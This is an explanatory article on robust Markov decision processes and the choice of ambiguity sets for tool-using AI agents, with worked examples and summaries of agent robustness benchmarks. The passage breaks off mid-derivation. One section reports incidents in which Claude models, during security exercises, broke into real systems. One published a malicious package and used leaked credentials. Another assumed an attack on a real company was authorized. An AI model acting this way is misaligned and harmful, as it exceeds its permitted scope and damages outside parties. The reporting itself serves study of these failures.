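# Choosing ambiguity sets for AI agents whose environments change

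## Robust MDPs and the set of plausible environments

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a task as a sequence of decisions, each of which changes the situation in which the next is made. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and reward, uses the same model. Planning with an ordinary MDP requires one table of probabilities for how the environment responds to each action. A robust MDP uses a set of such tables, called the ambiguity set (many papers say "uncertainty set"), and the aim is to find the rule for choosing actions that has the best worst-case result across the set.

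Robust MDPs suit agents that will run in conditions their builders cannot fully specify. However, their guarantees depend on the set of plausible environments, which someone has to choose because no theorem determines it.

### The parts of the model

Take a software agent that keeps a company's customer records up to date by calling tools: a database, a supplier's web service, a channel for putting questions to staff. An MDP describes the agent's work with these ingredients:

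- States, written s. A state describes the situation at one moment, for example which records still need changing and what the last tool call returned.
- Actions, written a. The agent can send an update, retry, run a test first, or ask a person.
- Rewards, written r. Each step earns a number, positive for a correct update and negative for delay or a damaged record.
- A transition kernel, written P. For every state and action, it gives the probability of each possible next state.
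- A discount factor, written γ, between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead counts for γ to the power t of its face value, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent.

A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy uses only the current state; a history-dependent policy may also use everything that happened before.

The Markov assumption is that the current state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next. It seldom holds exactly for tool-using agents, because they usually see only part of the state. The agent above sees the output of its calls, but not the load on the supplier's servers or another user's edits to the same record. Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that hidden variables of this kind make an environment look history-dependent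 to the agent. Two identical calls can return different answers because of an earlier event the agent didn't see. Designers can reduce this problem by including recent outputs in the state description, but they usually can't eliminate it.

### Planning for one kernel and planning for many

For a policy π and a kernel P, the return is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\,\big]$$

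Here rₜ is the reward from step t, which may depend on the state, the action and the next state. The symbol 𝔼 is the average over the runs possible under π and P, each weighted by its probability.

The ordinary objective is to find the policy with the highest return for one given kernel. The usual route is the Bellman equation, which defines the value V(s) of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

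$$V(s)=\max_{a}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state, and the value of a state is the value of its best action. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives the standard proof that this relationship, the Bellman equation, has exactly one solution, which yields an optimal policy that can be stationary and deterministic.

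The discussion so far assumes that P is known. In practice, the planner has a nominal kernel, which is its best single estimate of P, typically from logged transitions or a simulator. A policy that is optimal for the nominal kernel may do badly under a kernel quite close to it, because small errors in the probabilities compound over many steps. The chosen policy's return is also lower, on average, than the planner estimated. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, connect this bias with the "optimizer's curse": the policy with the highest estimated return tends to be one whose return was overestimated.

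The robust objective replaces the single kernel with an ambiguity set 𝒫:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;R(\pi,P)$$

A policy's robust value is its lowest expected return over all the kernels in 𝒫. Solving a robust MDP means finding the policy with the highest robust value. If 𝒫 contains only the nominal kernel, this is the ordinary MDP problem.

Work on MDPs with imprecise probabilities goes back to the 1970s. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, extended the Bellman equation to sets of transition kernels. The modern form took shape in the journal versions of these two papers, both published in 2005. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, built the set of kernels from an observed history of the process and proved that the problem is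 computationally hard for sets of arbitrary shape.

### The adversary

The literature commonly describes the inner minimum as the move of an adversary, sometimes called "nature". The planner chooses a policy knowing that the adversary will see it and then pick the kernel in 𝒫 under which the policy performs worst.

The adversary in a robust MDP is a device for computing a lower bound on a policy's performance. Using it does not require assuming that the environment is hostile. A supplier that changes its web service, for example, has no interest in making the agent fail. The adversary is given knowledge of the policy only because the bound must hold for that policy under every kernel in the set, including the worst one for it. A planner who assigned probabilities to the kernels and averaged over them would get a higher value, but one that depended on getting those probabilities right.

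Iyengar follows a convention from decision analysis in which "uncertainty" means randomness with known probabilities and "ambiguity" means that the probabilities themselves are unknown. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) accordingly describes the decision maker as "risk neutral but ambiguity averse". Such a planner values a gamble with known odds at its average payoff and is pessimistic only about which kernel is the true one. An operator who also wants to avoid rare bad runs under a known kernel needs a different objective, or rewards that penalize those runs heavily.

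### One update by hand

In its simplest form, the robust Bellman equation inserts a minimum into the ordinary one:

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

Here 𝒫(s,a) is the set of next-state distributions that the planner considers possible after action a in state s. In the equation, the adversary chooses separately for each state-action pair. This independence assumption is called rectangularity, and Iyengar warns that it is not always appropriate.

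Suppose the record-keeping agent has an update ready to send. The next state will be either "saved", with a current value of 10, or "damaged", with a current value of 2 because somebody will have to repair the record. The discount factor is 0.9. The agent can send the update directly, for a reward of 0, or do a dry run first, for a reward of −1. The nominal probability of reaching "saved" is 0.9 for a direct send and 0.95 after a dry run. The planner trusts the second figure more, so the true probability is allowed to range from 0.7 to 1 for the direct send but only from 0.9 to 1 after the dry run.

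With the nominal probabilities the direct send looks better:

- Send directly: 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2) = 8.28
- Dry run first: −1 + 0.9 × (0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2) = 7.64

For the robust update, the adversary sets each probability. Since "saved" is worth more than "damaged", the lowest allowed probability of "saved" is the worst one:

- Send directly: 0.9 × (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2) = 6.84
- Dry run first: −1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2) = 7.28

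The maximum is now 7.28, so the update sets the state's value to 7.28 and the preferred action changes to the dry run. If the nominal probabilities were correct, this change would lower the expected value by 8.28 − 7.64 = 0.64, with the values of the two next states held fixed. A robust planner takes this kind of loss whenever the actual transition kernel is not the worst case it planned for.

A full solution repeats the update for every state, using the new values each time, until the values stop changing. Discounting guarantees that they converge, because each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. The worst distribution can change between sweeps. If "damaged" later became the more valuable state, the adversary would switch to the other end of each range.

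### Estimation error and environment shift

Two different situations can justify allowing the range from 0.7 to 1, and papers often don't distinguish between them. For instance, *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) motivates its set with a true kernel that is "unknown or subject to perturbations".

When one fixed but unknown kernel governs the environment, the planner must estimate it from a finite number of transitions, so the estimated frequencies contain errors. The founding papers were mainly concerned with this estimation error, which can greatly reduce performance even in a toy problem. Wiesemann's lecture slides, *Robust and Data-Driven Markov Decision Processes*, use the cart-pole task, where a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. A policy computed from an accurate model kept the pole up for 32.67 seconds per run,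 compared with 4.68 seconds for a policy computed from estimated probabilities. Robust planning from the same flawed estimates raised the time to 15.76 seconds. This is only about half of the original performance, on one small task, but it shows that an ambiguity set can be worth using.

Estimation error shrinks with data. If the logs cover every state-action pair repeatedly, a confidence region (a set built to contain the true kernel with a stated probability) shrinks toward the true kernel, and the ambiguity set can shrink with it.

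Environment shift is a difference between the environment a policy was built for and the one it is used in. It can occur because a supplier releases a new version of its service, a simulator leaves out something that matters, or the customers change. Wang and colleagues start from this problem and use an adversary to represent "possible yet unknown environmental shifts". Collecting more logs from the old environment may not help, because they only make the estimate of that environment more precise.

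A planner who sizes the ambiguity set only by statistical confidence loses protection against change as the logs grow. Suppose 90 per cent of the agent's logged direct sends succeeded. A rough 95 per cent interval for the success probability runs from 0.84 to 0.96 after 100 sends, and from about 0.894 to 0.906 after 10,000. If the supplier then changes its service and the true probability drops to 0.85, the interval from 100 sends still contains it, but the interval from 10,000 does not. The first interval covers the change only because it was based on so little data.

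Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish estimation error from environmental change in their notation. They place sets of the same fixed radius σ around the true nominal kernel and around its estimate, then study the difference between the worst cases in the two sets. More data moves the estimate towards the true nominal kernel but does not change σ, which expresses how much change the planner wants to withstand. The evidence for choosing σ has to come from other sources, such as release histories, past incidents and knowledge of how the system works.

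### What a robust guarantee says

Write P° for the kernel that the agent actually meets. The guarantee is

$$\text{if } P^{\circ}\in\mathcal{P},\ \text{ then }\ R(\pi,P^{\circ})\;\ge\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi,P)$$

A policy's robust value is its lowest expected return over all environments in the ambiguity set. So if the true environment is in the set, the policy's expected return there is at least its robust value. This holds whether the true environment differs from the estimated one because of estimation error or because the environment has changed.

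The guarantee applies only if the true kernel lies in the set. In the worked example, the dry run has a robust value of 7.28, assuming that "saved" has a probability of at least 0.9. If the true probability is 0.8, the action's value is −1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2) = 6.56, which is below the robust value. A policy may still do well under a kernel outside the set, by luck or because that kernel is mild.

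When the set is estimated from data, it contains the unknown parameters only with some probability. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010), the working paper behind the article by Wiesemann and colleagues, that probability is 1 − β, so the resulting policy reaches its worst-case performance with confidence of at least 1 − β. The confidence can be higher because the policy may reach that performance even when the set misses the true parameters. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) builds on this by seeking the smallest set that still makes the robust value a lower bound. In both papers the probability refers to the sampling of data from a fixed kernel, so a 95 per cent confidence region does not give 95 per cent confidence about next year's version of the supplier's service.

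The condition P° ∈ 𝒫 also requires more than wide probability ranges. Every kernel in the set uses the same states and actions, so none can represent a new kind of failure that those states and actions leave out. If the environment changes in response to the agent, the condition holds only if the set already contains the resulting environment. The guarantee applies to the average return over runs, measured with the designer's specified rewards, so a single run can fall well below the robust value even when the guarantee holds.

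Making the set enormous would secure containment, but it can also change the robust choice. If the set includes every possible kernel on the given states and actions, the probability of "saved" can be anything from 0 to 1. With the next-state values still at 10 and 2, the worst case is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for the direct send and −1 + 1.8 = 0.8 for the dry run. The robust choice goes back to sending directly, because in the worst case the dry run lowers the reward by 1 without making "saved" any more likely. Wang and colleagues describe the same trade-off in general terms. A weak adversary misses changes that the agent could really face, while an overly strong one makes it prepare for unrealistic worst cases.

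## Listing what can change and which changes move together

A robust policy's guarantee covers only the transition kernels in its ambiguity set, so the designer starts by listing how the environment could differ from the nominal one. For a language-model agent that calls tools, the list usually includes tool faults, renamed parameters, reordered outputs, interfaces whose behaviour drifts, changed user requests, changed economic conditions and stale memory. Transition kernels can represent some of these changes directly, and others only after the designer redefines the states or actions.

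### Which part of the model a change alters

Each entry on the list alters at least one of these parts of the model:

- Transitions. The same action in the same state leads to a different mix of next states, for example because a supplier's service fails more often. A set of kernels represents this directly.
- Observations. The world behaves as before, but the agent receives different information about it. An MDP has no separate place for observations, because it assumes that the agent sees the state. If the designer counts the received text as part of the state, a new output format becomes a transition to a different next state.
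- Available actions. A set can represent the loss of a tool, as a kernel under which all calls to it fail, but it can't represent a new tool that nobody listed.
- Rewards. An outcome becomes worth more or less than before. Kernels contain only probabilities, so they represent this only through a change to the states.
- The state space. Something happens that no state describes, so no kernel in the set can represent it.

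Splitting states lets a designer represent a change in rewards as a change in transition probabilities. Suppose the supplier charges 1 per update tool call today and may charge 3 next year. Because the reward r(s,a,s′) can depend on the next state, the designer can split "saved" into "saved, charged 1" and "saved, charged 3". If the ambiguity set allows any probability from 0 to 1 for the higher charge, the expected charge for a successful update ranges from 1 to 3. This works only for prices the designer thought of.

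### Faults and changes in tools

Timeouts, server errors and rate limits alter the transitions. A set of kernels can represent them if the state includes the result of the last call. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured how well agents cope with such faults. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two collections of tasks. One was GAIA, with 165 general-assistant questions that require web browsing and work with files. The other was a set of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. Their measure of fault robustness is

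$$R_{\text{fault}}=\min\!\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}}{\text{Acc}_{0}},\,1\right)$$

Acc₀ is the share of tasks the agent completes under normal conditions, and the numerator is the share it completes when some tool calls fail. An agent that drops from 80 to 72 per cent scores 0.9. Environment robustness is the same ratio measured with altered data formats and tool interfaces instead of failed tool calls, and prompt robustness is measured with reworded instructions.

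The test software selected each call for a fault with probability 0.2. Timeouts made up 30 per cent of the faults, server errors 25, rate limits 20 and network failures 15, and the remaining 10 per cent were truncated, malformed or empty replies. Most models' scores were close to 1 on τ-bench and stayed high on GAIA.

The test was milder than the 20 per cent figure suggests. In the published pseudocode, the software retries a call selected to fail up to three times before passing the fault to the agent, with recovery probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. A fault therefore reaches the agent on 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021 of calls, or about 2 per cent. The scores measure how well an agent copes with faults, so a planner who wants a range for the failure probability has to get it from the operator's own service records.

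To test environment robustness, Rabanser and colleagues changed names such as "flight_number" to "flightNumber", rewrote 14:00:00 as 2:00 PM and wrapped replies in an extra layer. Most scores were again near the maximum. But the agents received the new parameter names in their tool definitions, and the test software converted them back to the original names before running each call. The researchers point out that the experiment did not include migrated database schemas, new interface versions or shifting document layouts.

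An unannounced rename can do more damage, and its effect in the model depends on how the designer defined the actions. If an action is "update record 1042", the rename lowers the probability that the action succeeds, because the agent may write an invalid call. If an action is the literal text of the call, calls with the old name start to fail and calls with the new name start to work. A model with a fixed list of permitted calls that omits the new name can represent only the failures.

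Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of changes under the name OpenAgent. They group these into changes to the user's query, to the available tools and actions, to the observations, and to the whole domain at once. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, one by supervised fine-tuning (imitating worked examples) and the other by reinforcement learning. The training set was 6,050 questions about places, distances and ticket prices, which the model had to answer by calling 12 tools. They then altered the environment and tested both versions on 880 new questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after the last training step. Ranges cover separate tests in which they altered different tools.

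| Change | Part of the model | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 82 | 91 |
| Different layout of returned data | Observations | 82 | 90 |
| Random characters as a tool's name | Actions | 60–68 | 79–91 |
| Tool returns nothing | Transitions, observations | 46–62 | 50–69 |
| Tool returns an error that names a replacement | Transitions, observations | 49–65 | 89–90 |
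| Price tool applies a different discount | Transitions | 69–76 | 92–93 |
| Tools depend on each other in the reverse order | Transitions | 40 | 44 |
| Request buried in irrelevant text | Observations | 75 | 61 |
| Medical registration in place of map queries | All of them | 59 | 88 |

"Interface change" is too broad for one entry in the inventory. A new layout barely reduced accuracy, while reversing the order of the tools cut it by about half, even though the documentation described the new order. Changes to names, rules and prerequisites should each have their own entry.

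The two rows about failing tools also matter for choosing states. In both tests, another tool could do the job. The reinforcement-learning version did as well as usual when the error message named that tool, and much worse when the reply was empty. A single "call failed" state would average over these two situations, so it is better to use a separate state for each.

Errors can also spread through a run. Lv and colleagues point out that an altered observation enters the agent's history and influences all its later decisions. Their model is far weaker than the leading agents of late 2026, so the table is more useful for comparing kinds of change than for predicting how a current agent would score. They found the same trends after replacing the distance tool with a commercial map service, so the pattern was not just a product of the simulation.

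### Changed user requests

A user's request is part of the state in which a run begins. If customers start asking for refunds more often than address changes, the mix of starting states changes while the transition kernel stays the same. The designer can represent this change in the kernel by adding a "waiting for a request" state, from which the agent moves to each type of request with some probability. The ambiguity set can then allow a range for each probability.

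Rewording an instruction is a change in observations, because the tools still respond to a given call in the same way. To measure prompt robustness, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five versions of each instruction with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of ordinary users. Robustness scores varied widely between models. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers attribute the difference to τ-bench's narrow range of valid tool calls, which limits the damage from a misreading. On GAIA, a misread question can lead the agent to run a completely different web search.

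The OpenAgent results are also a reason not to rank agents by a single robustness score. The reinforcement-learning version was more robust than the fine-tuned version to most changes to the tools, but it lost 30 percentage points when irrelevant text surrounded the request, while the fine-tuned version lost 7.

Customers' preferences may also change, for example from fast updates to slower but fully documented ones. This alters the rewards. A set of kernels built for the old rewards would still produce a policy that aims for fast updates.

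### Changed economic conditions

A change in economic conditions alters many transitions at once, and often the rewards too. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) put 11 language models in charge of the finances of a simulated consumer lender for 132 months. The company started with $15 million in cash. Each month the agent could make up to 20 enquiries and then choose one action: close the books to get an accurate financial report, try to raise money through debt or equity, or do nothing. A run ended in failure when cash fell below zero.

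In the simulation, 16 per cent of the runs lasted all 132 months. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the economy turned from favourable to adverse. Two finance professionals who played the same simulation built up more than $150 million in cash during the early good years, and both survived. Most of the models still had roughly their starting cash when conditions worsened. But Qwen3.5-9B, one of the smallest models in the test, built a reserve of about $100 million and survived in 80 per cent of its runs.

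Every run followed the same economic history, so the results may not carry over to a different sequence of good and bad years. The agents were ordinary prompted models, and nobody computed a robust policy for the simulation, so the results don't show how much an ambiguity set would have helped.

The simulation does show why a planner should treat economic conditions as a common cause. The probability that an attempt to raise money succeeds is

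$$p=p_{\text{macro}}\times m_{\text{company}}$$

where the first factor depends on the economy and the second on the company's own condition. Both also depend on whether the company wants debt or equity. A downturn can make both kinds of funding harder to get in every state of the company, while also affecting its monthly income.

A designer can represent a downturn in two ways. If the state includes the phase of the economy, a downturn is an ordinary transition from "expansion" to "recession", and the ambiguity concerns how likely that transition is. If the state leaves out the phase, a downturn looks like a switch to a different kernel. Including the phase lets the policy use it, for instance to raise cash while lenders are still willing.

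The company's debt works similarly. New borrowing increases later payments and makes further loans harder to get. If the state includes outstanding debt, borrowing moves the company to a worse state but doesn't change the kernel.

### Stale memory

An agent's memory can become wrong without any change in how the environment works. In the finance simulation, GPT-5.4 took no action in 99 per cent of the months. It looked into the company's situation only at the start, and from month 1 to month 27 it reasoned from increasingly outdated information. Memory can also spread errors between tasks. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists persistent memory that carries compromised information between sessions among the risks of agentic systems.

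In MDP terms, the agent is treating an old state as the current one. The designer can reduce the problem by adding the age of each stored record to the state. Suppose other people change a customer record with probability q each day, independently of other days. An n-day-old copy is then still current with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.02, a 30-day-old copy is current with probability 0.55. If the planner knows only that q is between 0.01 and 0.05, the probability that the copy is current is between 0.21 and 0.74.

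A set of kernels can represent this range, and the policy can then determine when the record is worth checking again. The formula covers only records that were correct when the agent stored them. If the agent may have stored a wrong value, the state also needs to show whether anyone has checked the entry.

### Recording ties between changes

The unknown q in this example determines the probabilities for records of every age. If q is 0.05, all old copies are less reliable than they would be at 0.01. A planner can record such ties by describing the kernels through their common causes. Let u be a list of causes, such as the interface version, the state of the economy and the rate at which records change, and let U contain the combinations that the planner considers possible. The ambiguity set is

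$$\mathcal{P}=\{P_u : u\in U\}$$

where P_u is the kernel that results from the causes in u. To build it, the planner writes down a range for each cause and marks every state-action pair that the cause affects. A new version of the supplier's interface, for example, affects direct sends and dry runs but not questions to staff.

Suppose the record-keeping agent handles 40 types of record through that interface. Direct sends succeed with probability 0.9 under the old version and 0.6 under the new one. If the designer records that all 40 types change versions together, the set contains two kernels, one for each version. If each type could have either probability independently, the set would contain 2⁴⁰ kernels, about a trillion. In all but two of them, some types would be on the old version and others on the new. The robust policy would have to guard against these mixtures as well, which can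 lower its robust value.

Tied changes happen together, but their sizes can differ. The new version might reduce the success rate to 0.6 for invoices and leave it at 0.88 for addresses. The planner can write both numbers into the kernel for the new version.

Faults can also be correlated over time. Rabanser and colleagues drew each fault independently. With a fault on 2.1 per cent of calls, about 19 per cent of ten-call tasks would meet at least one, and a retry would usually fix it. If the supplier were instead completely down for 2.1 per cent of the time, in outages much longer than a task, the average failure rate would be the same. But only about 2 per cent of tasks would be affected, and every call in those tasks would fail. Retrying would then be useless, and the agent should wait or ask a person.

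In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) used a grid game in which a hidden "weather" variable is a common cause of changes in how reliably the agent's actions work and how fast it uses energy. The game also has hidden rules, noisy observations and a point at which the agent's abilities drift. With all of these active, the best of five models won 50 per cent of games on the smallest grid and 38 per cent on the largest. The researchers also tested some of these conditions separately, but they ran only five games per setting, too few to predict the combined effect by adding up the separate ones.

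The table below lists the common causes of each kind of change. The last column matters because a change that the agent can provoke depends on the agent's policy, so the planner has to consider what the agent will do when choosing the range for that change.

| Change | Common cause | What moves with it | Can the agent provoke it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool faults | Outage or heavy load at a supplier | All calls to that supplier while it lasts | Partly, since frequent calls trigger rate limits |
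| Renamed parameters, reordered outputs | New interface version | All calls that use the parameter or read the output | Rarely |
| Drifting tool behaviour | New rule or prerequisite at the supplier | All tasks that use the tool, and the order of their steps | Rarely |
| Changed user requests | New product, policy or group of customers | Wording, mix of tasks, and what counts as success | Yes, as users adapt to the agent |
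| Economic downturn | Economic cycle | Income, access to funding, interest rates | Usually not, though its own borrowing worsens its terms |
| Stale memory | Time since the last check, or a bulk edit by others | All decisions based on the same records | Yes, by failing to check or by storing errors |

### A shift outside the modelled states

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. It had disclosed three of them in July, after finding them in a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

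Suppose a designer had modelled such an exercise as an MDP. The states would describe the practice machines and what the model had learned about them, and the reward would depend on finding the hidden information. The designer could make the set of kernels very large by allowing the practice machines to respond in any way. The set would still contain no kernel in which an outside company loses data, because no state describes that outcome. The reward would not penalize it either.

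The model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public collection that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

Adding "connected to the real internet" to the list of states would have only partly fixed the problem, because the agent would still have needed to work out which state it was in. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence to the contrary. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

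The incident with Claude Opus 4.7 involved a different missing variable, which was whether anyone had authorized the attack. The model recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. In reruns with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model was much less likely to proceed.

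Designers can also make this kind of shift impossible. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the exercises had been properly cut off from the internet. Before the incidents, the company had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. It has since added a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests, and it expects that other gaps remain.

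## Rectangular sets: what they make computable and what they cost

A planner can include ties in the ambiguity set, such as the one between the record-keeping agent's 40 record types. But the standard algorithms for robust MDPs ignore ties between states, and many also ignore ties between actions. They solve the problem for a larger set in which the tied parts vary independently. This makes the worst case quick to compute, but it can lower the robust value, sometimes to zero.

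### Two forms of independence

An ambiguity set is (s,a)-rectangular if the adversary can choose the next-state distribution of each state-action pair without regard to the others. Write 𝒫_sa for the distributions it may use after action a in state s. The whole set then contains every combination of one distribution from each 𝒫_sa:

$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{(s,a)}\mathcal{P}_{sa}$$

An s-rectangular set keeps ties between the actions of one state but not between states. Here each member of 𝒫_s is a list of distributions, one for every action in s:

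$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{s}\mathcal{P}_{s}$$

If the adversary can lower the success probabilities of a direct send and a dry run by up to 0.2 each, the ambiguity set is (s,a)-rectangular. If the two reductions together can't exceed 0.2, the set is only s-rectangular, because a larger reduction for one action leaves less for the other. Every (s,a)-rectangular set is also s-rectangular.

Grand-Clément gives a test for s-rectangularity. Any two kernels in the set can be combined into a third by copying each state's transitions from one or the other. The set is s-rectangular exactly when every such combination also belongs to it. The set for the 40 record types fails this test, because copying the invoice transitions from the old version and the address transitions from the new one gives a kernel that the planner has ruled out.

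A planner can turn any set into a rectangular one by adding all the missing combinations. The result is the rectangular extension, the smallest rectangular set that contains the original:

$$\mathrm{Rec}_{s}(\mathcal{P})=\prod_{s}\{P(s,\cdot):P\in\mathcal{P}\}\qquad \mathrm{Rec}_{sa}(\mathcal{P})=\prod_{(s,a)}\{P(s,a):P\in\mathcal{P}\}$$

The (s,a)-extension contains the s-extension, which contains the original set. A larger set gives the adversary more options, so the robust value can only stay the same or fall, and the size of that fall is the loss from rectangularity.

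### How the worst case splits by state

Finding the worst kernel for a fixed policy looks like a search over whole environments. With an s-rectangular set it becomes an ordinary MDP, which Grand-Clément calls the adversarial MDP:

1. Fix a stationary policy π. To pick a kernel, the adversary picks a member of 𝒫_s for each state s.
2. These picks combine freely, so they work like actions in an MDP with the same states. The adversary's reward is the negative of the planner's.
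3. An ordinary MDP has a stationary deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. For the adversary, such a policy is one fixed pick per state, which is a kernel in 𝒫.
4. The adversary can therefore find the worst kernel with a Bellman equation that has a separate minimum for each state:

$$v(s)=\min_{P_s\in\mathcal{P}_s}\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P_s(s'\mid a)\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big]$$

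If the set isn't rectangular, the worst transition probabilities for different states may not occur together in any of its kernels. The equation still has a solution, but it gives the policy's worst-case value over the s-rectangular extension, which is a valid lower bound on the worst-case value over the original set. Software that solves the equation will ignore the set's constraints between states without warning.

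To find the best policy, the planner also maximizes over the action probabilities in each state. Under (s,a)-rectangularity, each action has a single worst-case value, whatever probabilities the policy assigns. The worst-case value of a random mixture of actions is a weighted average of these values, which can't exceed the largest of them, so a deterministic choice is enough.

Under s-rectangularity, randomizing can raise the guaranteed value. In the update from the record-keeping example, the direct send has a nominal value of 8.28 and the dry run 7.64. Each 0.1 reduction in an action's success probability lowers its value by 0.72. If the two reductions can total at most 0.2, the adversary can lower either action's value by 1.44. The best deterministic choice is the direct send, which guarantees 8.28 − 1.44 = 6.84. A fair coin flip between the two has a nominal value of 7.96. The agent uses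 whichever action the adversary weakens only half the time, so the loss is 0.72 and the guarantee is 7.24. Under (s,a)-rectangularity, each action could lose the full 0.2, and the best guarantee in this update would be 6.84, which is 0.40 lower.

The table summarizes what Grand-Clément proves for closed sets (sets that include their boundary). A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its kernels.

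| Ambiguity set | Worst case of a fixed stationary policy | An optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| (s,a)-rectangular | Splits by state and action | Can be stationary and deterministic |
| s-rectangular and convex | Splits by state | Can be stationary, but may have to randomize |
| s-rectangular, not convex | Splits by state | May need memory |
| General | Can be NP-hard to compute | May need memory |

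In the first two rows, one policy is best from every starting state, even compared with policies that use memory. The robust value is also the same whether the planner or the adversary commits first.

Grand-Clément points out that when a policy is randomized, it is hard to explain to practitioners why a random number generator made part of a decision. But if one unknown number determines all the uncertain transitions in a state, the policy needs to randomize between at most two actions there, however many tools the agent has.

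### How long the computation takes

An (s,a)-rectangular update compares one number per action. An s-rectangular update is harder, because the planner has to find the best mixture against an adversary that spreads a shared budget over the actions. The 2026 paper *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* gives fast methods for sets of the form

$$\mathcal{P}_s=\Big\{p_s:\ \sum_a d_a(p_{sa},\bar p_{sa})\le\kappa\Big\}$$

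Here p̄_sa is the nominal distribution, d_a measures the distance from it, and κ is the budget for the state.

The method picks a candidate value θ for the state and tests whether the adversary can lower every action's value to θ. For each action, it computes the smallest change in the probabilities that would lower the action's value that far, then adds up the changes. If the total is within the budget, the state's true value is at most θ. Otherwise it is higher. Repeatedly halving the interval of possible values finds the true value to any required accuracy.

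In the example above, lowering the value of the direct send from 8.28 to 7.24 requires reducing its success probability by 0.144, and lowering the value of the dry run from 7.64 to 7.24 requires a reduction of 0.056. These reductions add up to 0.2, the whole budget, which confirms the value of 7.24.

With S states and A actions, one sweep of an ordinary MDP takes time proportional to AS². For sets based on the 1-norm, which adds up the absolute changes in probability, the new method takes AS² log S, compared with AS³ log S for the best earlier method. A sweep takes AS² log A for two sets based on relative entropy, and AS³ for sets based on the 2-norm, which uses squared changes. These figures leave out a further logarithmic factor that depends on the required accuracy.

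The researchers also timed single updates on random problems with 10 to 100 states, using one processor thread. For the 1-norm, their method was 10 to 430 times faster than the commercial solver CPLEX and 10 to 280 times faster than Gurobi. For the 2-norm, it was 4 to 260 times faster than three commercial solvers. It was also consistently faster in complete runs, which included standard test problems such as Taxi and FrozenLake.

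The extra time needed to plan with an s-rectangular set is therefore a weak reason to prefer an (s,a)-rectangular one, if the set has the budget form and the planner can list the states. A language-model agent whose state is its whole conversation has far too many states for these methods, so its designer must first reduce them to a manageable number.

### Two interfaces, one of which works

Grand-Clément uses a small example to show that an optimal policy may need memory. The example can be retold with an agent that sends records through either of two interfaces, A and B, exactly one of which works. A record sent through the working interface is saved and earns a reward of 1 at the next step, while a record sent through the other is rejected and earns 0. In both cases the agent then receives a new record, so it sends records at even steps, starting at step 0, and receives any rewards at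 odd steps.

An attempt through A succeeds with probability p, and an attempt through B succeeds with probability 1 − p. The discount factor is 0.9.

**The working interface is known.** The agent succeeds every time and earns

$$\gamma+\gamma^3+\gamma^5+\cdots=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}=\frac{0.9}{0.19}\approx 4.74$$

**The working interface is fixed but unknown.** The set contains two kernels, p = 1 and p = 0. The agent flips a coin for its first attempt. If the record is saved, it keeps using the same interface, and if not, it switches for good. It loses half of the first reward on average and nothing after that:

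$$\gamma\Big(\frac12+\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}\Big)\approx 4.29$$

No policy can guarantee more, because the lower of its returns under the two kernels can't exceed their average. Averaged over both, any first attempt succeeds half the time, and later attempts can at best always succeed.

**Mixtures are also possible.** The convex set contains every p from 0 to 1. At p = ½, each attempt succeeds half the time through either interface, so the agent has nothing to learn. If it uses A with probability x, an attempt succeeds with probability q = xp + (1 − x)(1 − p). The value V of having a record ready to send then satisfies

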